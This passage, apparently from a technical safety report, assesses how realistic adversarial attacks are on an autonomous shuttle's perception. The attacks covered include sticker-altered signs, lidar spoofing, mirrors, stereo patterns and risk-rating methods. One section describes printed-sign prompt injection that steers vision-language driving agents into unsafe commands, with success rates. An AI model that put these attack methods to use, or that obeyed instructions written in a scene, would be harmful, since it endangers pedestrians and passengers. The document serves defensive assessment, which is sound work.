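According to Thomas, international nuclear regulators are extremely cautious about claims below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system. A designer who needs a lower figure often combines two channels. Suppose the shuttle brakes if either its camera or its lidar detects a pedestrian, and each channel misses the pedestrian on one in 10⁴ demands, where a demand is an occasion when the shuttle has to brake for someone. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the pedestrian on 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ of demands.

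Suppose someone attacks one demand in a million, using an object that deceives both channels half the time. The attack adds 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of failure per demand, which is fifty times the original figure. The table shows the effect on the fleet if each shuttle meets one demand an hour.

| | Demands a year | Probability that both channels fail | Missed pedestrians a year |
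|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | About 20 million | 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 |
| Attack | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |

Making the channels more reliable against ordinary misses barely changes the total. If each were ten times as reliable, ordinary misses would fall from 0.2 to 0.002 a year, but the attacker would still cause ten. Preventing an attack from deceiving both channels would help far more. If the object fooled the camera every time but left the lidar with its usual one miss in 10⁴, the 20 attacked demands would produce only 0.002 missed pedestrians a year. A second channel therefore helps against an attacker who cannot deceive it, but the 10⁻⁸ figure doesn't show whether this attacker can.

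### What failure-free hours can show

Road testing has the same weakness. Supporting a claimed failure rate *r* takes 4.6/*r* failure-free hours at 99% confidence and about 3/*r* at 95%. For a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, 95% confidence still requires 3 × 10⁸ hours, which would take the whole fleet 15 years instead of 23.

Suppose that some combination of poster and lighting always makes the shuttle fail to detect a pedestrian, and that this combination occurs naturally once in a billion hours, which is well within the claimed rate. The probability that no shuttle encounters it during those 15 years is e^(−0.3), or about 74%. The operator would probably finish the test with no recorded failures and a correct claim, but an attacker who reproduced the combination would succeed on the first attempt.

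Less strict targets are easier to test but have the same problem. Thomas gives the example of the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which needed a failure probability of no more than 10⁻³ per demand. Testers could demonstrate this with 99% confidence by running about 4,600 demands without a failure. Those tests would still provide no evidence about kinds of demand they did not include.

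Testers can also stage attacks themselves. If they try one sticker 3,000 times under representative conditions and it never works, they can claim with 95% confidence that it works less than once in a thousand attempts. An attacker who hears about the result will use a different sticker. Successful defences against known attacks therefore provide limited evidence about untried ones.

### Methods that avoid an attack rate

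Engineers have proposed several ways to deal with attackers without predicting how often they strike. One is to read IEC 61508 as treating the weakness as a systematic failure. Developers would then use the standard's prescribed methods to reach what Ladkin's (2019) mailing-list message *IEC TR 63069* calls a "systematic capability" matching the SIL, without having to invent an attack rate. But those methods were designed mainly for mistakes in specifications and code, so a team could apply all of them carefully and still produce a model that a sticker can fool. The required systematic capability also depends on how much risk the function controls, regardless of how capable the attacker is.

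The security levels in IEC 62443 are based on grading the attacker. Rolle (2014), in *SIL upstream and downstream, EUROCAE document 039/ ED-80*, notes that the security standard separates the level a system needs, the level it achieves and the level a component is capable of, whereas engineers use "SIL" for both the requirement and the result. With this distinction, a team could record that the shuttle needs to resist skilled attackers but so far resists only unskilled ones. Braband (2016), in *What's Security Level got to do with Safety Integrity Level?*, compares the two scales to see which security levels a SIL can cover.

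*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) shows how the grading might work in practice. The railway operator and the safety authority decide which attackers a system has to withstand, then can adjust the level according to where an attack can come from, whether anyone could trace it and how much harm it could do. The paper acknowledges the criticism that this concentrates too much on the attacker's capability and may leave out some attack scenarios. The criticism is particularly relevant to stickers, because an expert might spend months finding a pattern that works, but anyone can print it afterwards. If an expert published a design, a vehicle designed to withstand only unskilled attackers could immediately become inadequate.

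A third approach is to assume that the attack happens and work out what follows. In *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a 2015 mailing-list exchange, Ladkin argued that an event's consequences depend on the system's properties in the same way whether or not the event was deliberate. An analyst can therefore treat an attack as an event that either happens or doesn't, and trace its effects through the usual diagrams. For the shuttle, this means replacing the 10⁻⁸ for "both channels miss the pedestrian" with 1 and checking whether anything else prevents a collision. In *Think like a hacker but act like an engineer*, Edwards similarly recommends that analysts of industrial plants start with the functions that must not fail and then look for ways to attack them.

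This suits the sticker better than the other two, since engineers can check an attack's consequences but not its motives. However, it does not distinguish easy attacks from nearly impossible ones. If the team assumes that someone has deceived every sensor and disabled the brakes, no vehicle would pass. The team still has to decide which attacks to assume and justify leaving out the rest.

### Whether to put numbers on attackers

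The remaining option is to estimate how often attacks will happen, which would supply the *a* in the formula above. Ladkin thinks this is a mistake because the estimate would depend on social circumstances, which can change quickly while the engineering stays the same. His example in *The Notion of Security Risk* is the probability that an attacker has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something. He considers such circumstances out of place in an engineering measure.

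He would instead grade what is possible, on a scale of five levels. At level 1 nobody knows about the vulnerability, at level 2 someone knows about it but has no way to exploit it, and at level 3 an exploit exists. At level 4 there is a way to get the exploit into the system, and at level 5 the exploit is in the system. An outside attack that doesn't modify the system can't go above level 3, because there is nothing to install. On this scale, no technical barrier remains for a poster that fools the shuttle once someone has designed it.

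He argues convincingly that attack rates are unstable, but that does not rule out using probability. Thomas defends failure probabilities for software partly because they can express limited knowledge as well as chance, and probabilities can express an analyst's uncertainty about an attacker's plans in the same way. An operator with a limited budget also has to choose between defences, and any choice implies some view about which attacks are more likely. Some analysts already combine faults and attacks in one diagram and calculate with both. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, note that dependent events are hard to represent in these diagrams, so an analyst may misidentify the routes an attack could take. They think the uncertainty in such estimates has prevented anyone from producing a single meaningful measure of risk.

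Past attacks don't give a reliable rate either. In 2017 attackers disrupted the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The World Economic Forum (2021) calls this the first cyberattack aimed directly at human life, and says the attackers worked through more than a dozen steps over three years. An analyst counting such attacks in 2016 would have found none, although this one was already in preparation.

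A more serious difficulty is that the attack rate depends on the defences. Attackers change their methods when developers retrain a model, whereas rain doesn't become more common when a model is retrained to cope with fog. If the developers reduce the failure probability for the worst kind of input from 0.9 to 0.01, an attacker can switch to the next worst. The weights and the failure probabilities depend on each other, so an estimate based on last year's attacks may be wrong as soon as the developers act on it.

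Numbers are more useful for calculating how many attacks the shuttle could tolerate. Johnson and Kelly suggest using probability in a related way, to indicate how much confidence an assurance argument needs or to test how sensitive its result is to an assumption. In the two-channel example, attacks cause as many missed pedestrians as ordinary failures when they affect 2 × 10⁻⁸ of demands. Across 10,000 shuttles, that is one attack every two and a half years. An assessor can use this figure without predicting the attack rate, by deciding whether it is safe to assume that attacks will be rarer. That assumption probably isn't safe when the attack is a poster that anyone can print.

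The developers could then try to make the attack succeed less often. If they cut its success rate from one in two to one in a thousand, it would take 200 attacks a year, rather than 0.4, to cause the same harm. Testers can measure the success rate of any attack they can stage, so the perception developers can work to it as a requirement.

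## Judging which attacks on perception and planning are realistic

Testers can measure how often an attack works by staging it, but they can't stage every attack in the literature, so someone assessing the shuttle has to choose which ones to test. The headline success rates in papers are a poor basis for that choice because they can measure different things. A rate of 90% can mean that a model misread nine video frames in ten, or that a car missed the stop sign on nine drives out of ten. Most published figures for traffic signs are per frame.

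### From a wrong frame to a wrong manoeuvre

An attack succeeds at the model level when the learned component gives a wrong output for one frame. It succeeds at the vehicle level when the vehicle then does something it should not, such as driving on towards a pedestrian. The same attack can succeed often at the model level but rarely at the vehicle level.

At 50 km/h the shuttle needs about 26 m to stop, assuming the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it at 5 m/s². Its sensors can detect a pedestrian at 60 m. An attacker has to keep the pedestrian hidden over the 34 m in between, which the shuttle covers in 2.4 seconds, or 24 frames. After that the shuttle can't stop in time, though late braking would still make the collision less severe.

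Perception software usually includes a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame and ignores an object until it has been detected several times. If the shuttle's tracker needs three detections in a row, an attack that makes the detector miss the pedestrian in half the frames, at random, has about a 15% chance of hiding the pedestrian from the tracker for all 24 frames. If the attack works in 90% of frames, the chance is about 98%. Making the shuttle brake for a pedestrian who isn't there is easier. Three false detections in a row are enough, so an attack that works in half the frames succeeds about 85% of the time.

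These figures wrongly treat the frames as independent. A sticker looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so an attack tends to work throughout one part of the approach and fail throughout another. An assessor therefore needs results from complete approaches, broken down by distance, because a per-frame average isn't enough to predict what the vehicle will do.

How realistic an attack is also depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate which input changes will mislead it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs, or design the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Manufacturers keep the software in production cars closed, so attackers will often have to rely on transfer.

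### Traffic signs and cars on sale

In the best-known sticker attack, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) hid a stop sign from an object detector by putting printed stickers on it. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the original paper reported success in 63.5% of cases against the model the stickers were designed for and 18.9% against other models. The experiment showed that printed stickers could still work when the angle and lighting changed. Because all the models tested were academic, it did not show that the stickers would fool a commercially available car.

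A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The researchers altered speed-limit signs without access to the system's internals, and reported that the signs consistently fooled the classifier in real driving. This is much closer to what an assessor wants, although a result for one product is weak evidence about other products.

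Wang and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign, designing each on two publicly available machine-learning models. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from popular American-market brands, and drove them past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on the roof of a parking structure. Not every car read both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, machine-learning model, car and sign. They ran each combination three times. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

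Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two worked on all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6%. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car. The published rates also predicted poorly which attack would succeed. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the 2018 stickers, at 18.9%, worked on one car on every run.

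An average success rate across four cars isn't much use to someone responsible for one vehicle. For the owner of the vulnerable car, the relevant rate is 100%. The failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If an attack fails in all three runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that it works less than about 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, since each run already gives the car many chances to read the sign, but they acknowledge that they could not do enough runs to check.

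### Why the laboratory figures fell

Wang and colleagues showed each of the four cars a sign for as little as one second, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the cars still behaved as if it were there. An ordinary object tracker usually drops a lost object within about three seconds, but these systems kept the sign until the car had passed its position. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

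Memory makes signs hard to hide, because the attacker has to succeed every time the system could have stored the sign. If the sign is readable from distance *d*, the car travels at speed *v* and storing a sign takes time *t*, there are *m* = *d*/(*vt*) such chances. If the attack works with probability *p* at each one, independently of the rest, then

*P*(sign stays hidden) = *p*ᵐ

*P*(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

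Suppose the shuttle can read a stop sign from 60 m away and takes one second to store it, so *m* is 4.3 at full speed. An attack with a 50% probability of working at each chance would hide a real sign on 5% of approaches but make a false one appear on 95%.

The researchers then applied this calculation to attack measurements taken at different distances. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the 2018 stickers fooled it in an average of 56.8% of frames. They almost always worked beyond 20 m but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 m, so a system with memory would probably have stored the sign before the vehicle reached it. The calculated success rate was 6.6%. A hiding attack from another paper worked in 87.1% of frames but in a calculated 45.1% of approaches, while the same paper's false-sign attack reached 87.6% of approaches. For a vehicle with this kind of memory, false signs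 deserve more testing than hidden ones.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car that showed no such memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car fooled by the stickers had it. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, but they couldn't inspect the software to find others. Poor transfer of attacks from public models to closed commercial ones is probably part of the explanation, especially for the car without memory.

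The researchers drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h) for safety, which may have made the cars look more resistant to attack than they would be on a road. Over the last 30 m, a car at that speed has about 13 one-second chances to store a sign, but at 30 mph it has only about two. By the formula, an attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign on 24% of slow approaches and 79% of fast ones. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands.

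The test measured whether the right symbol appeared on the dashboard. The driver could still see the sign and stop, but passengers in a driverless shuttle cannot step in this way. The result also does not apply to pedestrians, because they move. Software can safely remember a stop sign's position for a minute, but a pedestrian's position may be badly out of date after even a few seconds.

### False distances and shifted views

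An attacker can cause a collision by hiding an object or by making the vehicle misjudge the object's position. Lidar measures distance by timing reflections of its own laser light, so an attacker with a second laser can add false points to the scene. A camera offers some protection, because points in an empty part of the image look suspicious. Duke University's *WARNING* describes the frustum attack, in which researchers placed a few false points in front of or behind a real car, within the part of the camera's view that the car occupied. The camera data still supported the detection of a car, but the system's estimate of the car's position moved by several metres.

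The attack therefore defeats a fused system without deceiving the camera. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports its use against six perception designs, some using only lidar and others combining it with a camera. The attack also got past three defences designed to detect false lidar data. This weakens the argument that the shuttle's camera will correct the lidar, because the camera judges distance poorly and may not correct the lidar's error.

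However, aiming a laser at a sensor on a moving vehicle is much harder than printing a sticker. Miroslav Pajic, one of the Duke researchers, told Autonomous Vehicle International that he saw little risk of people attacking individual cars from the roadside, but more risk in military settings. An assessor also can't assume that a result for an older lidar applies to the shuttle's, which may be more or less vulnerable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on perception, cites researchers who studied newer lidars and found that some assumptions behind earlier attacks no longer held, but that attackers' capabilities had improved.

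*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) gives the camera and the lidar the same false object in the same place. The researchers simulated the effects of infrared projection and lidar spoofing on the sensor data and did not build the attack equipment. Their result is good evidence that fusion software can accept false data when the sensors agree, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could keep both signals aligned on a street as the vehicle approached.

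A mirror can disrupt lidar without aiming or electronics. In a study listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), Selma Yahia and colleagues examined how flat mirrors affect a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Reflections sometimes created obstacles in empty space and sometimes hid real ones from the lidar. A 0.18 m² mirror costing under $60 could produce a false object that the software classified as a vehicle with 74% confidence. The researchers traced the errors through planning and control to emergency braking and collisions, partly in simulation. This looks the most practical of the lidar attacks here, because a mirror works on every vehicle that passes and a shop window might do the same by accident.

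Some attacks work only at short range. *Invisible but Detected*, by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, reports a physical attack on lidar object detection at ranges of 1 to 14 m. At full speed, the shuttle covers 14 m in one second. An attack with that range couldn't stop the shuttle from seeing a pedestrian at 60 m and braking. It could still be dangerous if it made an obstacle suddenly appear at 14 m, because the shuttle would brake as hard as it could with passengers on board and traffic behind.

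#### The stereo-camera study

A stereo camera estimates distance from two pictures taken side by side. Software finds the same point in both and measures how far it has shifted, and a larger shift means a nearer object. The distance is *Z* = *fB*/*s*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the lenses and *s* the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, a point 20 m away shifts by 6 pixels. If the software matches the wrong point, it might measure 3 pixels and report 40 m, or measure 9 pixels and report about 13 m. Regular stripes make wrong matches likely because each stripe looks like the next.

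In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues reported in *Illusion of Depth* that attackers could control stereo-matching errors with simple repeating patterns. They found the weakness in two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one camera, a ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle seem up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. The breadth of the test strengthens the finding. The pattern exploits the way stereo matching works rather than the quirks of a particular trained model, so the attack depends less on transferring between models than a sticker attack does.

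They also tested the attack in a real driving setting, where half a second of it triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. Simulations showed that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that in the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the system estimated that part of the car was closer than it was. Half a second is five frames at the shuttle's frame rate, more than the three its tracker needs.

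In the braking result, the obstacle seemed too close. Making an obstacle seem 20 m too far away is more worrying for pedestrian safety, but the camera measurement alone doesn't show how late a vehicle would brake, since the vehicle might correct the estimate as it got nearer. The shuttle has a single camera and a lidar, so the attack doesn't apply to it directly. A team that replaced the lidar with a cheaper stereo camera would have to reconsider both the attack and accidental errors. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that patterns such as the stripes of a fence can cause the same error naturally.

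#### The perspective-shift attack

Marco Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used a film that bends light by a fixed angle, so that a camera or lidar sees a region slightly to one side of the intended one. Their study won the best paper award at the same 2026 workshop as the mirror study. They tested the film in simulation, in a laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle. A shift of 20° significantly affected the camera's lane detection and the vehicle's lidar-based estimate of its own movement. The researchers warn that such errors could send a vehicle into the opposite lane.

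Object detectors lost little confidence, even though objects appeared in the wrong places. For the shuttle, a pedestrian 42 m straight ahead would appear about 14 m to one side, probably on the pavement. The shuttle would still get a perfect score on a test that only counted detected pedestrians. But the attacker has to alter what reaches the vehicle's own sensors, which requires much more access than putting up a poster. Whether the attack is realistic depends mainly on who can get near the shuttles in the depot and at stops.

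### Attacks that work through prediction and planning

Prediction software estimates an object's speed from its successive positions, so a small error in position can become a large error in speed. If a frustum attack shifts the detected position of the car in front 2 m closer over half a second, the car appears to be travelling 4 m/s (about 14 km/h) slower than it is. According to Pajic, adaptive cruise control could wrongly infer from such errors that the vehicle in front was slowing down or speeding up.

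Some attacks work without causing a perception error. A cautious planner stops for an object in its path, so anyone can stop the vehicle by putting one there. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They needed no knowledge of machine learning, and better detection would not have helped, because the cones were real. This kind of attack mainly threatens availability, but a shuttle that stops on a tram line or in front of an ambulance can also cause harm.

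Other road users can attack an automated vehicle through the way they drive. In another paper at the 2026 workshop, Adibeh Emamy and colleagues trained a simulated attacker to interfere with automated vehicles using only physically possible manoeuvres, with no access to the vehicles' software. In highway tests, the attacker raised the victims' rate of failed trips by 10 percentage points. The results are preliminary and come entirely from simulation. Anyone with a car has the access this attack requires, but a real attacker would risk their own vehicle.

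A planner can also receive correct information too late. Lichen Xia and colleagues presented an attack that adds false objects to the detector's output while leaving the real detections intact, so that processing takes longer than a real-time system allows. The shuttle would travel another 1.4 m before reacting for every extra tenth of a second. They tested the attack on several detector designs, but such tests can't show the effect on a moving vehicle, which would depend on how its software handled late frames.

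Large networks that go straight from images to a driving plan have created further targets. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) presents an attack on planners that generate possible paths and score them, using altered inputs to subvert the scoring. The shuttle's modular design has no such component, although an update might add one to its planner. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Abdo et al., 2026) considers an attacker who uses another vehicle to divert a camera-based car from its route. Testers who count only collisions will record a diversion as a safe trip, even when the passengers end up where the attacker wants them.

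### Printed instructions and vision-language models

Some developers now use vision-language models, which take in images and text and output text, to interpret unusual road scenes. These models can treat words in the scene as instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied whether an attacker could exploit this with a printed sign that a person could also read.

The driving test used DriveLM, a research agent that prompts a model with a series of questions about what the vehicle's six cameras show and then requests an action. In one scenario, the vehicle was stopped at a crossing while pedestrians walked in front of it, and the correct action was to brake. The researchers added signs to the images and counted how often the model gave the attacker's chosen command. The attack succeeded 81.8% of the time against GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, and about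 55% of the time against InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public parameters.

The researchers assumed an attacker who couldn't touch the vehicle or see inside the model, but could query the model beforehand and knew the developers' instructions to it. The sign's wording and appearance both mattered. One sign failed until the researchers changed its colours, with the text unchanged. This makes the attack harder than just holding up a placard, but someone who found a working sign could reuse it.

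The next table shows the share of images on which each model produced the attacker's command, with and without the sign. The DriveLM row uses images the researchers had kept out of the design process. In the other rows, a small robot car faced an obstacle and should have stopped.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
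| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign show that InternVL gave the attacker's command a third of the time on the new driving images even when nobody was attacking, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. A model that is wrong so often in ordinary scenes wouldn't be fit to control a vehicle. GPT-4o rarely made the error without the sign, so the sign caused nearly all of its failures. In one example, its explanation mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as evidence that going forward was safe.

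The robot tests used real paper, changing light and the robot's own camera, so they are stronger evidence than tests on edited images. But the researchers scored the commands the model gave in response to photographs. A full-size vehicle would issue many commands during an approach, and its other software might reject a command to drive into an obstacle.

Burbano and colleagues use "transferability" to mean that a sign also works on new images, rather than on a different model. They designed separate signs for the two models. In a related test with a landing drone, a sign designed for one image worked 84% of the time on that image but 48% of the time on new ones. A sign designed for several images worked on about 71% of new ones. An attacker on a street would need the more general sign, because the view changes as the vehicle moves.

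None of this gives a success rate for a production car, because the researchers tested two general-purpose models inside a research agent, not the software of any vehicle on sale. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026), The Drive asked experts whether the attack could happen on real roads, and one said it would only be a concern for a driving system that relied on a single source. The shuttle's sign reader chooses from a fixed list of signs, so it can't follow a written sentence.

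A manufacturer that added a vision-language model to handle rare situations would still have to take the result seriously. Developers also shouldn't assume that a newer model will be safer. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better reading. Later models may read even better, but they may also be better at ignoring instructions from strangers, so developers would have to test the model they intend to use.

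### Choosing attacks for the shuttle

An assessor can rule out some of these attacks based on the shuttle's design and others based on the threat model in the first section. In that model, the attacker has a copy of the perception software and can put up posters but cannot touch the vehicle. The table gives the results of both tests.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Closest setting to the road | Relevance to the shuttle |
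|---|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic signs (Wang and colleagues) | A printed pattern | Four commercial cars at low speed | High, especially for false signs |
| Mirrors (USENIX) | An object beside the road | Vehicle running Autoware, with simulation | High |
| Frustum attack (Duke University) | A laser aimed at the lidar | Six perception designs | Moderate, as aiming is difficult |
| False object in camera and lidar (*Cross-Modal Phantom*) | Two aligned signals | Simulated sensor data | Low until somebody builds it |
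| Stereo patterns (Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | A repeating pattern | Real vehicle at a test facility | None without a stereo camera |
| Perspective shift (USENIX) | Access to the sensors | Research vehicle | Outside the threat model |
| Printed instructions (Burbano and colleagues) | A printed sign and queries to the model | Small robot car | None without a language model |

The ratings in the last column are judgements, and a change to the shuttle could overturn several of them. The first row is rated severely because an attacker with a copy of the shuttle's own software could keep refining a pattern until it succeeded. In the white-box figures, one hiding attack still reached 45% after allowing for memory. Most of the sign attacks failed on commercial cars, but those attackers had to design their patterns on models other than the cars' own.

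An attack outside the threat model may still be possible. An operator who leaves shuttles unattended overnight has no good reason to assume that nobody can reach the sensors. If the assessor doubts that assumption, the film belongs back on the list, and testing it would be fairly cheap.

### Attacks outside research

There is little evidence that criminals attack vehicles in these ways. At the August 2026 workshop, Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego, gave a talk on why fifteen years of research, including several remote takeovers of ordinary passenger cars, had not led to similar attacks in practice. In another talk, André Weimerskirch of the security company Block Harbor said that confirmed incidents were still largely limited to vehicle theft and chip tuning (altering a vehicle's control software, often for more power). Both were discussing automotive cyberattacks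 in general. No publicly recorded crash appears to have been traced to a pattern designed to fool a perception model.

Lack of motive probably explains much of this. A thief can sell a stolen car, but there is no obvious way to make money by causing a stranger's vehicle to miss a stop sign, and a person who only wants to cause a crash has easier methods. The San Francisco protesters did have a motive, and they chose the simplest attack that worked. An operator might therefore expect crude interference well before attacks that use optimised patterns. Weimerskirch also warned that AI could make attacks cheaper and easier, which would bring in people who currently lack the technical skill.

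The absence of recorded cases is weaker evidence than it would be for break-ins, because a sticker leaves no intrusion to find and the attacker can remove it before investigators arrive. Unless the shuttle stored its camera images and somebody examined them, the crash would probably be recorded as an ordinary perception error. There were also few driverless vehicles to attack for most of the period Savage described, so we can infer little from the record about how people will treat a fleet of 10,000.

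## Analysing hazards and threats together and setting a robustness requirement

Besides a list of realistic attacks, the shuttle's developers need to know how well their perception model has to resist them. To work that out, safety engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under ISO 26262, and security engineers carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) under ISO/SAE 21434. Both teams analyse the same vehicle, but they can rate the same poster very differently.

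### Rating a hazard

A HARA starts with the item, which is the function under analysis and its boundary. Engineers list the ways the item could misbehave and the situations in which that could cause harm, then combine the two into hazardous events, such as "the shuttle does not brake while a pedestrian is crossing ahead".

Analysts rate each event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the vehicle is in the situation. E4 usually means more than a tenth of its operating time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the harm would be difficult or impossible for the people involved to avoid.

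A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. If none of the ratings is zero, the ASIL depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while lower sums require only ordinary quality management. The engineers then write a safety goal for the event, stating what the vehicle must do or avoid, and assign it the event's ASIL.

Lisova, Čaušević and colleagues show in *A Systematic Way to Incorporate Security in Safety Analysis* how an attacker can change a hazard's rating. They rated unintended acceleration on a highway in a car with an electronic accelerator as S3 for severity and E4 for exposure, but only C1 for controllability, because the driver could brake, use the clutch or turn off the engine. These ratings add up to 8, or ASIL B. They then assumed an intruder who could also disable the brakes, which changed the controllability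 rating to C3 and the grade to ASIL D for the same hazard. The stricter grade lowers the permitted rate of hardware failures tenfold, but they point out that this doesn't help against malicious faults. They think the stricter grade should instead change how the team designs and tests the system.

BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a code of practice better known as PAS 11281, gives similar examples for all three scales. An attack can hit a whole fleet at once, make unlikely situations credible, or confuse a driver who might otherwise have avoided a crash. The code warns that an ASIL based on random failures may therefore be insufficient.

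### Rating an attack

A TARA starts with the vehicle's assets and the properties of each that need protection. For each property, security engineers describe a damage scenario, the harm that would follow if the property were lost. They rate its safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts separately as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety ratings correspond to the severity classes in ISO 26262, so a damage scenario that could kill someone is rated severe.

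Next, the engineers write threat scenarios and break each one into attack paths, which are sequences of steps. They rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low. A common method is to score the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity for access and equipment an attacker would need. The more an attack requires, the less feasible it is. The threat scenario usually takes the rating of its most feasible path.

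Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The team then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or retain it. If they decide to reduce it, they write a cybersecurity goal.

### A joint workflow for learned perception

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the two procedures for camera perception in automated vehicles. It organises the analysis around five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness.

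In step 1 of the paper's workflow, the safety and security teams agree on one item definition. The item in the paper is a perception module that takes camera images and passes a list of objects, or a labelled image, to the planner. In step 2, the safety team works out how each weakness could degrade the module, while the security team lists assets and the properties to protect. In step 3, the teams identify hazards and threat scenarios. Steps 4 and 5 produce an ASIL for each hazard and a risk level for each threat. In step 6, the teams set safety goals and decide how to treat the threats, and they can compare the results.

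For poor robustness, the hazard is a misclassification caused by crafted inputs that leads to a crash or a missed detection. Pavlitska and colleagues rate it C3 because a vehicle at automation level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. The related threats received these ratings:

| Threat | Attack feasibility | Risk | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted object in the scene | Medium: physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
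| Manipulated images in the training data | High: easy injection | High | Monitoring of dataset integrity |
| Sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium: physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

Analysing hazards and threats together reveals differences that the safety or security team might miss alone. Pavlitska and colleagues found that implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, had a relatively low safety impact but posed a higher security risk because an attacker could produce them deliberately.

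The ratings are less convincing, starting with exposure. In ISO 26262, exposure is rated for driving situations, such as approaching a crossing. The joint workflow includes the crafted input in the hazard, so a team could easily rate how often the vehicle meets an attack instead. For the shuttle, "pedestrian ahead" is E4, which with S3 and C3 gives ASIL D. "Pedestrian ahead beside an adversarial poster" might look like E1, which would give ASIL A. Adding the attacker to the situation would lower the grade by dividing situations too finely, which the standard warns against.

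One of the feasibility ratings contains a similar mistake. The paper rates the feasibility of an attacker placing an unfamiliar object in front of a vehicle as medium because the object is a "rare input", but an object that is rare on the road can still be easy to put there.

The poisoning rating has little support, because the only reason given is "easy injection" and how easy injection is depends on where the images come from. Almost anybody could add pictures to a dataset that accepts public uploads, but adding them to the shuttle developers' own recordings would require access to the fleet, the storage or the people who label the images. Pavlitska and colleagues also exclude the training pipeline as not directly affected by network weaknesses, even though a poisoning attack has to go through it. Including the pipeline in the TARA would have required them to trace the attack path, which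 could then have justified a rating.

The mistake may not change the result much, because elsewhere the paper rates high impact with medium feasibility as high risk. If poisoning could cause a crash, its risk would stay high even if its feasibility were lowered by one step. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own judgement for the ratings, without using incident data or having several experts check them. The workflow is a reasonable agenda for a meeting between the two teams, but another project should not copy its ratings.

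### Hazard studies, control loops and combined trees

Other methods are less closely based on the two standards. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) set out a seven-step risk assessment to go with PAS 11281, which staff at the same consultancy, Adelard, had written. The team (1) agrees the scope and lists the assets, (2) chooses which threats to consider, (3) resolves conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, (4) looks for hazards, vulnerabilities and causes across the whole design, (5) works out specific attacks, (6) ranks them by consequence and the capability they require, and (7) reviews the defences and the remaining uncertainty.

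They tried step 4 on a golf cart converted into a self-driving taxi with a learned object detector. They used a hazard and operability study (Hazop), in which a team applies prompts such as "no action" to each data flow and asks what could cause that deviation and what would follow. The team included malicious acts among the causes. They assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge, because anyone can buy a production vehicle and practise on it.

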